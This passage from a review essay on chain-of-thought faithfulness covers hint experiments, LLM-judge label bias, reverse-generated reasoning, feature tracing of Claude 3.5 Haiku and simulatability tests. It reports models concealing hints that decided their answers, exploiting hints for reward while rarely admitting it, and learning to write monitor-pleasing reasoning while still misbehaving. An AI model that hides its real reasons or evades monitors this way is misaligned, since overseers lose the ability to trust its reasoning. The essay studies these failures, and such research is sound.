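Suppose the problem is to find the positive whole number that gives 182 when multiplied by the next whole number. A model that has been given the answer might write "Let's try 13. 13 × 14 = 182, so the answer is 13." Every step is correct, but nothing explains why anyone would try 13. A useful derivation would start from the square root of 182, which is about 13.5. A student model trained on many answers like the one quoted may learn to name a number confidently and then defend it.

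The annotator who highlighted the film reviews also knew the labels in advance, and those highlights helped. But the classifier only had to learn which words mattered, and never had to highlight a new review. The student has to write the reasoning itself, without the answer that guided the original writer.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measure in three ways how much such reasoning depends on the answer:

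- *Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's words that reappear in the reasoning. It leaves out words that are already in the question and gives rare words more weight.
- *Trajectory anchoring* is how much seeing the answer reduces a model's uncertainty about each next piece of the reasoning. If four continuations are equally likely without the answer and two with it, uncertainty falls from two bits to one.
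- *Probabilistic anchoring* is how much easier the answer is to predict for a model that has read the reasoning. If the answer's average surprise falls from 3 bits per piece of text to 1.5, the score is 0.5.

A high score on the last measure isn't always a fault, because good reasoning should make its answer easier to predict. Trajectory anchoring measures the problem more directly, since it compares the writer's situation with the student's.

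Peng and colleagues found that telling the writer not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced the overlap in words but increased trajectory anchoring, meaning that the reasoning depended more on the answer. They compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then think of it more, because they have to keep checking that they aren't. The measurements don't show that the model was doing anything like this checking.

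In their own remedy, the model first writes a skeleton. Each step has a label, such as plan, infer, evaluate or backtrack, and a short description without results, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the skeleton. It can see the answer throughout. In a stronger version, the researchers first train a model to write in this format and then use its reasoning to train the student.

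The table shows the anchoring scores, which Peng and colleagues put on a common scale, and the results for one student model, Qwen3-8B. ArenaHard tests models on open-ended requests, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| How the model wrote the reasoning | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | ArenaHard | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 33.3 |
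| Told to hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 35.0 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 56.3 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, with a trained writer | – | – | – | 59.5 | 44.2 |

Before this training, the student scored 70.0 on AIME, so ordinary backward reasoning cut its score by more than half. The best version of the remedy recovered only about 30% of the loss. Peng and colleagues conclude that the data taught the student harmful habits of reasoning. That may be part of the explanation, but the training questions came from LMArena and included little competition-level mathematics, so the student might have lost some of its skill even if the reasoning in the data had been perfect. The anchoring scores were also measured on reasoning from a much smaller model than the one that wrote the training data.

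A smaller experiment included reasoning that a model had written without seeing the answer. On ArenaHard, students trained on it scored 45.2, compared with 44.0 for ordinary backward reasoning and 55.1 for the best skeleton version. Reasoning written without the answer can't be a rationalization of it, so the skeletons' lead of about 10 points over it must have some other cause, perhaps that they teach the student to plan. Running the same comparison on AIME would help show how much of the fall in mathematics came from learning to justify.

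## Planted hints and mental arithmetic: model rationales that leave out the cause

Researchers who generate training data deliberately give a model the answer, but an ordinary prompt may also contain an answer, for example if a user says what she thinks. The model may then adopt her answer and write a chain of thought that doesn't mention her.

Hint experiments test whether a model's rationale leaves out the cause of its answer. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to another option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint is the likely cause, because nothing else has changed. The researchers then check whether the model's chain of thought mentions the professor.

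The hint may not be the cause of a changed answer, because models sometimes change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Suppose researchers ask a model 100 questions twice without a hint, and on the second run four answers change to the option the researchers plan to hint at. The table shows invented results for a strong hint and a weak one.

| | Strong hint | Weak hint |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that move to the hinted option | 34 | 8 |
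| Moves where the reasoning mentions the hint | 15 | 2 |
| Uncorrected rate | 44% | 25% |
| Moves expected by chance | 4 | 4 |
| Moves due to the hint | 30 | 4 |
| Corrected rate | 50% | 50% |

The hint did not cause the chance moves, so there was no influence for the reasoning to mention. These make up half of the moves under the weak hint but only about an eighth under the strong one. Without the correction, the reasoning would therefore seem less faithful under the weak hint, even though it mentions both hints equally often when they cause the move.

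*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) uses a related measure, the rate of unmentioned moves minus the chance rate. For the strong hint, this is 19% minus 4%, or 15 percentage points.

Either correction needs a good estimate of how often the model would switch to the hinted option by chance. If the hint points to the right answer and the model was wrong the first time, the model may get the question right on its second attempt without using the hint. Chance switches will then be concentrated on the hinted option, and a correction that assumes they are spread evenly over the options will miss most of them.

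### One model, several rates

Turpin and colleagues (2023) used an unstated cue. They arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the next question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks when the models were biased towards wrong answers.

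*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

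*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the six-hint experiment on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each hint in turn, always pointing to a wrong option. Five of the hints added text to the prompt and together produced 10,276 switches to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, read the reasoning that accompanied each switch and classified 69.7% of the cases as acknowledging the hint. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended little on model size.

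| What the hint claimed | Switches | Acknowledged, by Sonnet 4's reading | Acknowledged, by keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
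| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young notes that models acknowledge hints about breaking rules more often than social pressure in their reasoning. Part of that gap may be due to chance. The sixth hint only moved the target option to position A, and it produced 186 switches, about 3% of attempts. If roughly that many switches in every row happened by chance, excluding them would raise the acknowledgment rate from 35.5% to about 50% in the top row and from 79.4% to about 84% in the bottom row. The gap would shrink by about a fifth but remain large.

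The two right-hand columns differ most for the professor hint. The keyword method counts any reference to an expert's belief and sends only the remaining cases to a panel of models. Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A chain of thought can mention the professor's view, work through the question and reach the same option. The mention would alert a reader to the hint, but she still wouldn't know that the hint had determined the answer.

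The results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much these choices matter. Its reasoning mentioned hints 39% of the time in the study by Chen, Benton and colleagues and 59% in one by Chua and Evans. In Young's data, the rate was 74.8% as judged by Sonnet 4 and 94.8% by the keyword method. Young suggests that the hints in the newer study were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that the two studies defined acknowledgment differently. Quoting any of these figures as the model's faithfulness would be a mistake.

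Young also searched for hint-related words separately in the reasoning and the final answer. These words appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of answers. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but final answers tend to be short, and a model may have learned to give only the option and its main support. Either way, a user who sees only the answer usually gets a justification that omits the hint.

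### Newer models and their training

Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) that it had no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning, because recent models no longer regularly showed the misbehaviour that such tests relied on. But Dhoot and colleagues found that such tests still work on 2026 models. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. When a simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag near the question, all eleven models chose that answer more often than chance.

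The rate above chance at which models moved to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but ranked in the middle for omissions, while GPT-5.5 followed a moderate number and left the largest share of them out of its reasoning.

Each model answered only 60 questions, so small differences between models mean little. A more serious problem is that OpenAI and Google release only a summary of the chain of thought, as does Anthropic for its newest models. A summary may leave out a hint that the full chain of thought mentioned, which may partly explain GPT-5.5's high rate.

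To find out where omissions come from, Dhoot and colleagues tested four versions of OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. The version trained to imitate example reasoning followed hints most often but also mentioned them most often. It often derived the correct answer, noted the conflict with the hint and then wrote that it would go with the hint. After direct preference optimization, the model followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own finding. A final stage of reinforcement learning didn't undo this tendency.

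Preference pairs could have this effect if annotators or LLM judges prefer a confident derivation to an admission that the model copied the answer. Training on those pairs would then make rationales more plausible and less faithful. Dhoot and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they caution that their result covers one family of models. Comparing the pairs used for OLMo-3 would show whether the preferred responses omit the copying more often than the rejected ones.

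### Labels that change a judge's verdict

An LLM judge's prompt can also contain something that affects its verdict but is irrelevant to quality. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small language models to pick the better summary in each of a series of pairs. In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so they were similar in quality. When two people checked 100 pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

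The judges saw the pairs without labels, with labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older extraction program, with those labels swapped, and with uninformative badges. The table shows how often each judge chose summary 1 in 1,000 comparisons when the prompt asked for a verdict and a brief reason.

| Judge | No labels | Summary 1 labelled as the language model's | Labels swapped | Uninformative badges |
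|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts, but when the labels were swapped, all five judges still chose summary 1 at least three quarters of the time. If they had favoured whichever summary carried the language model's label, they should have moved to summary 2. Tapwal and colleagues describe the swapped condition as strong anchoring in one place and negligible anchoring in another. The counts show that irrelevant text can tip a near tie, but they do not show that the judges were acting on what the labels meant.

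To measure rationalization, Tapwal and colleagues took the pairs of summaries on which a judge gave the same verdict with and without misleading labels, and checked whether its explanation had changed. The summaries are the same in both cases, so a new explanation can't come from new evidence.

Tapwal and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. They convert each explanation into an embedding and calculate the distance between the two as (1 − c)/2, where c is a similarity score that runs from −1 for opposite embeddings to 1 for identical ones. Two unrelated explanations would usually have a distance of about 0.5 or less. They report distances of 0.75 to 0.81, which seems too high for two explanations of the same verdict. These figures may instead be another measure they define, of how many explanations changed by more than a set amount.

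Another measure was whether each explanation was closer in wording to a description of the side the labels favoured. Mistral-7B scored about 0.43, Llama-3.1-8B between 0.25 and 0.35, and the other judges at most 0.10. Judging whether 0.43 is high would require scoring explanations written without any labels in the same way.

A different test, by Tapwal and colleagues, gives better evidence about the rationales. They padded one summary with redundant text and compared three ways of prompting the judge.

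| What the judge did | Shift in verdicts towards the padded summary | Explanations that echoed the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a verdict with a brief reason | 4–11 points | 30–55% |
| Considered four criteria, then gave a verdict | 9–14 points | 48–70% |
| Wrote notes with quotations, then scored from the notes alone | 0–2 points | 15–26% |

The criteria of accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency appear to have made the judges more susceptible to padding, perhaps because a judge can describe extra length as completeness. Having to quote evidence first seems to have helped, but judges that did so also called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties. That agrees with the human checkers on near-identical summaries, though such a judge might also miss real differences. The five judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave quite differently, and Tapwal and colleagues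 give no confidence intervals.

When a second message corrected the swapped labels, the judges also revised 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the simplest prompt, compared with 5% to 22% when they had to quote evidence first. The experiment did not include a comparison in which the second message repeated the same labels, and Wu's tests of LLM judges showed that models often switch merely because someone asks them to reconsider.

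### Mentioning a cue and using it

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) measures two rates. The *verdict shift rate* is the share of verdicts that change when two responses exchange labels, such as "human" and "LLM". The *cue acknowledgment rate* is how often the written rationale refers to the label. The second rate means little without the first, because a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the labels does nothing wrong by never mentioning them.

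A rationale can also mention a cue that didn't affect the verdict. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) examined how LLM judges explain their verdicts on responses with citations. When the cited response won, the rationales consistently described it as better supported or easier to verify. But rationales for ties sometimes mentioned the citations too, so a judge may detect a cue without acting on it, and counting mentions wouldn't distinguish these cases from ones where the cue affected the verdict.

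Unlike a professor's hint, citations also sound like a good reason for a verdict, so a judge can openly name them as a merit. If the citations don't support the text, that rationale is still faithful, but the verdict is flawed. An omission is more likely to mislead when nobody would accept the cue as a reason.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examined which cues most affect LLM judges that inspect AI agents' work. A statement that the work contains a certain fault moved verdicts much more than a request to check for the fault. The effect was largest when the statement came from an expert in the field and smallest when it came from another LLM judge. The effect fell by about half when the cue appeared in the middle of the agent's record instead of in the instructions. On four of five datasets, cues more easily led judges to fail good work than to pass bad work.

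Giving some weight to an expert's opinion is reasonable, and people do it too. The rationale becomes a problem when it presents the expert's conclusion as something the judge found in the work. An engineer who reads the rationale would then count the expert's opinion twice.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In all of these experiments, researchers inferred the cause of an answer by changing the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, instead examined the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from units called *features*, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 9. They could then trace which features influenced the answer, directly or through other features.

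For 36 + 59, they found that the model uses parallel paths. On one, features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 produce a rough estimate of the total. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 trigger something like an entry in a memorised table, which gives 5 as the last digit of the sum. If the rough estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

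When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding it to 3 and 5 to make 9. Barez and colleagues point out that this account leaves out the memorised table.

The schoolbook account is a good justification, because anyone can follow it and confirm that the answer is 95, but it is wrong about how the model reached that answer. The model probably produced the usual account because its training text contains many descriptions of carrying and none of the paths inside the model. Nisbett and Wilson think people explain themselves in much the same way. It is less clear whether the model's account is a confabulation, since nobody knows whether it makes sense to call a model sincere.

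The model also produced 95 without writing anything first, so it had no record of intermediate steps, as with Ericsson and Simon's well-practised routines. The question was ambiguous too, because "How did you get that?" often means "How does one get that?", and carrying is the right answer to the second question. Researchers could offer the model both descriptions and ask which one applied to this sum.

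One addition problem in one small model can't show how often self-explanations fail. The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained on random preferences could report much of how they weighted attributes. Both results would make sense if a model describes its own decisions well only when training has taught it a suitable description. Training examples that show what Macbeth likes could teach a model to describe those preferences, but no text describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers.

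Lindsey and colleagues also found a case in which the model fitted its chain of thought to a hint. They gave it a trigonometry problem that was too hard for it and suggested that the answer was 4, and it wrote out a derivation ending in 4. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, tracing the features showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4. A hint experiment alone could have shown that the hint affected the answer, but not that the model had made up a step to reach it.

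### Leaving out a cause or giving a false one

In most hint experiments, researchers see only that the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model computes many things at once, and a few sentences can't include them all. The stated reasoning might still have helped produce the answer.

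Zaman and Srivastava tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a hint led the models to switch answers, their reasoning didn't mention it in at least 80% of cases, by the usual count. For these cases, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. They also trained models to unlearn individual steps of their reasoning. For one model, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

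These tests show that the written reasoning often contributed to the answer, but they don't show that it gave the reader the main cause. Suppose a letting agent tells a man that a flat is perfect for him. He then lists the flat's merits, finds the list convincing and signs the lease. The list contributed to his decision, but he would never have written it without the agent's remark. If his sister read the list, she would learn something true but still not know why he had become interested in that flat. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints given to models similarly acted in part through reasoning that didn't mention them.

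Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. They argue that if a model omits the hint only because space is limited, some of its other attempts should mention it. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. With metadata hints and marked options, extra attempts made little difference.

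The model could score almost 90% while mentioning the hint in only 13% of attempts, because the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentions it would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Repeated attempts are useful for detecting that a hint has some influence, but a person who reads a single chain of thought needs to know how likely it is to mention the hint.

Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought needn't describe every internal computation, but they require it to name the causally important factors and relate them correctly. By that standard, it should mention a hint that reversed the answer. The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that an omission doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, and both want researchers to check chains of thought in more than one way.

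### Steps that a model has to write down

Barez and colleagues argue that chains of thought are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability. The evidence that they aren't sufficient is strong, and includes the hint experiments, the addition study and cases in which a model makes an error in a written step but continues as if it had written the correct one. In one example, a model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16 but calculates the perimeter using the correct length, 13, which must have come from something other than the written step.

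The addition study also supports the claim that written rationales aren't necessary, since Lindsey and colleagues learned how the model added without relying on its written reasoning. That support is limited because tracing features takes specialists and a lot of work, and for long tasks nobody has a practical substitute for reading the text.

Barez and colleagues worry that other researchers rely on chains of thought without checking them. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on the subject. From the results, they estimate that 21.7% of the papers use a method or make a safety argument that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The share was 40% among the 35 medical papers and 38% among the 37 papers on autonomous robots, though the exact percentages are uncertain because these groups are small.

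Korbak and colleagues (2025) emphasise a different use for chains of thought, which is to monitor them for signs that a model intends to do something harmful. For this, the text doesn't have to explain everything, as long as it reveals the harmful plan. They argue that it often will, because some tasks can be too hard for a model to complete without writing down intermediate steps, which makes the text part of the computation.

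Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with hints that a model has to work out. An invented example is "The answer is the option whose number is the remainder when 7 × 46 + 13 is divided by 4." If a model can't do this sum without writing it out, its use of the hint will be visible in its reasoning. Emmons and colleagues reported that Google's Gemini models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but followed complex ones little more often than chance.

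Dhoot and colleagues found much the same in most of their eleven models. The rate at which GPT-5.5 moved to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, measured above chance, fell from 0.38 for simple hints to 0.05 for complex ones. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always mentioned them in its reasoning. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest rate for complex hints, at 0.17, although it received a different kind of complex hint.

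This is good evidence for the claim by Korbak and colleagues, but it doesn't show why a model might ignore a complex hint. The model might be unable to work the hint out, or writing out the sum might make it less inclined to use the result. Dhoot and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish the two. If the second explanation is right, complex hints are safe for a reason that may not apply to a model with a goal of its own.

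Whether a task is hard also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues measured how much more accurately each model worked out a hint when it could write first. A model that succeeds 95% of the time with writing and 40% without it would score 0.55. On multiplying long numbers, GPT-5.5 scored between 0.44 and 0.56, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored at most 0.12, so it could do nearly all of these multiplications without writing. As models improve, fewer tasks will require them to write out their steps, and developers will have to repeat such tests for every new model.

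Models often wrote out a hint when they had no need to. For every combination of model and complex hint type, the rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30%, even where writing made little difference to accuracy. Dhoot and colleagues find this encouraging but fragile, since nothing forces a model to keep doing it. When Baker and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, the models learned to write such reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

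A model may also need to write some text before answering, even if the answer doesn't depend on what the text means. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems when they could first produce a row of dots, which allowed extra computation but contained no information for a reader. Models trained on corrupted reasoning can also perform about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Researchers therefore have to show that an answer depends on the content of the steps, for example by changing a number in one step and checking whether the answer changes to match.

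These results concern different kinds of cause. If a model has to write out a sum to solve it, the sum will usually appear in its reasoning. A model can prefer the longer response or defer to a professor without writing any steps, so its reasoning need not mention either. Monitoring the reasoning is therefore more likely to catch an elaborate plan than a simple bias. Barez and colleagues accept that written steps may be part of the computation in hard tasks, and suggest judging faithfulness task by task.

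Barez and colleagues also think it is fair to expect faithful reasons from models, even though people so often fail to give them. This is partly because people's accounts can be checked against documents and other evidence, whereas developers often use chains of thought without such checks. They add that training can teach a model to keep its real thoughts separate from what it says, which people are not normally trained to do. The magistrates who listed the factors in the Bail Act are a partial counterexample, since their profession had taught them which reasons were acceptable. But a model's reasons are much easier to test than a magistrate's, which is a good reason to hold the model to a higher standard.

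## Explanations that help others predict a model

Hint experiments check whether an explanation mentions one cause that researchers planted. People who read explanations usually want to learn something broader, such as how the model will answer in other cases. A doctor who reads a model's explanation for diagnosing one patient with heart disease would like to predict its diagnosis for the next patient. A faithful explanation should help her do this because it identifies the details the first diagnosis depended on.

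Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a test. They ask a model whether a patient has heart disease, and it gives an answer and an explanation. They then choose a second patient who differs from the first in one or two details, such as age. Another model, the predictor, gets the details of both patients and the answer about the first patient. It predicts the original model's answer about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

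The *simulatability gain* is the resulting rise in the predictor's accuracy:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

A predictor that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor gets 70 of 100 guesses right without explanations and 80 with them. The gain is 10 percentage points. The normalized gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%, because errors fall by a third, from 30 to 20. Both figures are net, so the explanations may have corrected 10 guesses and spoiled none, or corrected 16 and spoiled 6. A negative score means that they spoiled more guesses than they corrected.

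### Eighteen models and seven thousand pairs

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, using 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets contain records of people, and the models had to predict outcomes such as diabetes, the return of breast cancer, or whether an employee would soon leave. Both cases in each pair came from the records, which avoids impossible combinations such as an executive on a trainee's salary. The seventh dataset contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Five models, four of them among the 18, served as predictors, and the results below are averages over all five.

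Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalized gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The table includes the lowest and highest results.

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain (points) | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
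| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 7.5 | 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 9.3 | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |

Size matters mainly among small models. The normalized gain rose with each increase in size across the six Qwen 3 models, but the second smallest of the four Gemma 3 models did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than both the smaller and the larger Claude model. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 more time to reason made little difference.

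The explanations still helped overall when Mayne and colleagues reworded the prompts, left out predictors, or hid the first answer from the predictors. The normalized gain shrank when the two cases differed in more details, which makes sense if an explanation mainly describes what mattered in one case.

The normalized gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the car dilemmas, where the explanations of all four Gemma 3 models made predictors less accurate. In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let it continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, since the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Anyone who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the second choice incorrectly.

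For 5% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. But their definition doesn't require that any predictor would have guessed right without the explanation, so some of these pairs may have been hard to predict anyway. Models also sometimes answer inconsistently, which no explanation can fix. Even someone who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a normalized gain of only 77.8%.

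The test also measures knowledge of the model rather than of medicine, and an explanation can accurately describe how a model reaches a poor judgment. Explanations helped predictors most when the models had answered with high confidence, although only 57% of those answers were correct.

### Borrowed explanations

An explanation could help a predictor even if it contains nothing specific to the model that wrote it. For example, most capable models will mention chest pain and age when they explain a diagnosis of heart disease. A weaker predictor can learn from such an explanation which details capable models tend to treat as important.

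Explanations also reduce the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes. When the first model's answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Any sensible argument for the first answer might have had the same effect.

To test for this kind of general help, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. They used the three best models in each family.

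| Model family | Normalized gain from its own explanations | Normalized gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The borrowed explanations kept about nine tenths of the normalized gain, so most of the help is general. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining tenth, the advantage of a model's own explanations, which is small but appears in all five families and is too consistent to be chance. If a predictor is wrong about 28% of the time without explanations, a model's own explanations produce roughly one more correct guess in a hundred than borrowed ones.

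One example shows what that extra information can be. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet's cited salary, rank, age and education. In the second case, the employee had been there longer and had more education, and GPT-5.2 changed its answer. All five predictors expected this change when they read GPT-5.2's own explanation, but none did when they read Sonnet's.

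Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves and that their explanations contain information nobody could derive from their answers. The check doesn't establish this, because the other models were explaining their own answers and had not studied the model whose answers the predictor had to guess. Morris and colleagues set a harder standard by showing their observers all 100 of a participant's choices. A comparable test would let an outside model study several hundred of GPT-5.2's answers before explaining a new one. If its explanations then helped the predictor as much as GPT-5.2's own, familiarity with GPT-5.2's habits would account for the gap.

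How much an explanation helps also depends on the predictor. The three weaker predictors gained 11 or 12 points, while the two stronger ones gained about 5. With explanations, the weaker three were right 77% to 80% of the time, about as often as the stronger two without them. So the explanations partly supplied information that a stronger predictor could work out alone.

### Influential sentences and useless words

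Researchers can also explain an answer without asking the model. To produce a *feature attribution*, software alters parts of the input text, records how the model's output changes, and ranks the parts by their influence. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, put such rankings into words with a fixed template ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences") and compared them with explanations the models wrote.

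Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the rise in the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly, across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| What the predictor read | Gain across the three models (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
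| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| An explanation the model wrote after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The attribution, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The bottom row shows that an explanation can be faithful without being useful. A word may have influenced the answer, but a reader who learns only that word can't tell what the model will do next. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the attributions in smoother prose, they helped the predictor less than the stilted template did.

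The large gains from chains of thought are weak evidence of how the models decided. In one case, a model noted in its reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The next question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would give a date, but after reading the reasoning it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The reasoning only contained a fact about the passage, which would help someone predict any careful reader's answer.

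Hong and Roth checked for this by giving GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another's answers. Llama's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. The other two were harder to predict, and even their own reasoning raised accuracy by an average of only 20.3 points. The gain from Llama's reasoning was therefore about nine tenths as large. This proportion is close to the one in the study by Mayne and colleagues, and Hong and Roth likewise conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task.

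The two studies had different results about which kind of explanation is best. Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for users helped predictors more than chains of thought, which were over five times as long. The difference between the studies is probably due to their tasks. Two questions about one Wikipedia passage often concern the same facts, and a longer explanation is more likely to cover them. With patient records, the predictor already has every fact and needs to know which ones affect the model's answer. A short explanation that names them is easier to use than a 700-word chain of thought.

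### Editing a text to change one's own answer

A model can also explain an answer by describing a change to the input that would have led to a different answer. Anyone can check this kind of explanation, called a *counterfactual self-explanation*, by making the change and running the model again. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), a model classifies a film review as positive or negative, then edits the review as little as possible to change its own answer. It then classifies the edited review without seeing the earlier exchange.

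For example, a model classifies "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as negative. It then replaces the criticisms, producing "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", and classifies the result as positive. Kalyvas and colleagues count such an edit as faithful because it changes the model's answer.

The tests covered ten models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and natural language inference. Larger models did far better. On film reviews, 4% of the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own answer, compared with 89% of the largest Llama model's. Across all the models, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points.

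Some of this improvement may come from skill at the task, since a model that writes well can turn a negative review into a positive one even if it can't identify which words determined its first answer. Most edits stayed fairly close to the original text, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it. Having another model write the edits would help test for this, as it did in the study by Mayne and colleagues. If the other model's edits changed the answer just as often, the results would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

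The film reviews came from Zaidan and Eisner and included the phrases that people had highlighted as reasons for each label. The inference examples had similar highlights. Kalyvas and colleagues could therefore measure how much of each edit fell on text that people considered relevant. They also varied the prompt. One version kept the model's original answer in the conversation while the model wrote the edit. Another told the model to list the words that had caused its answer and then change only words on the list.

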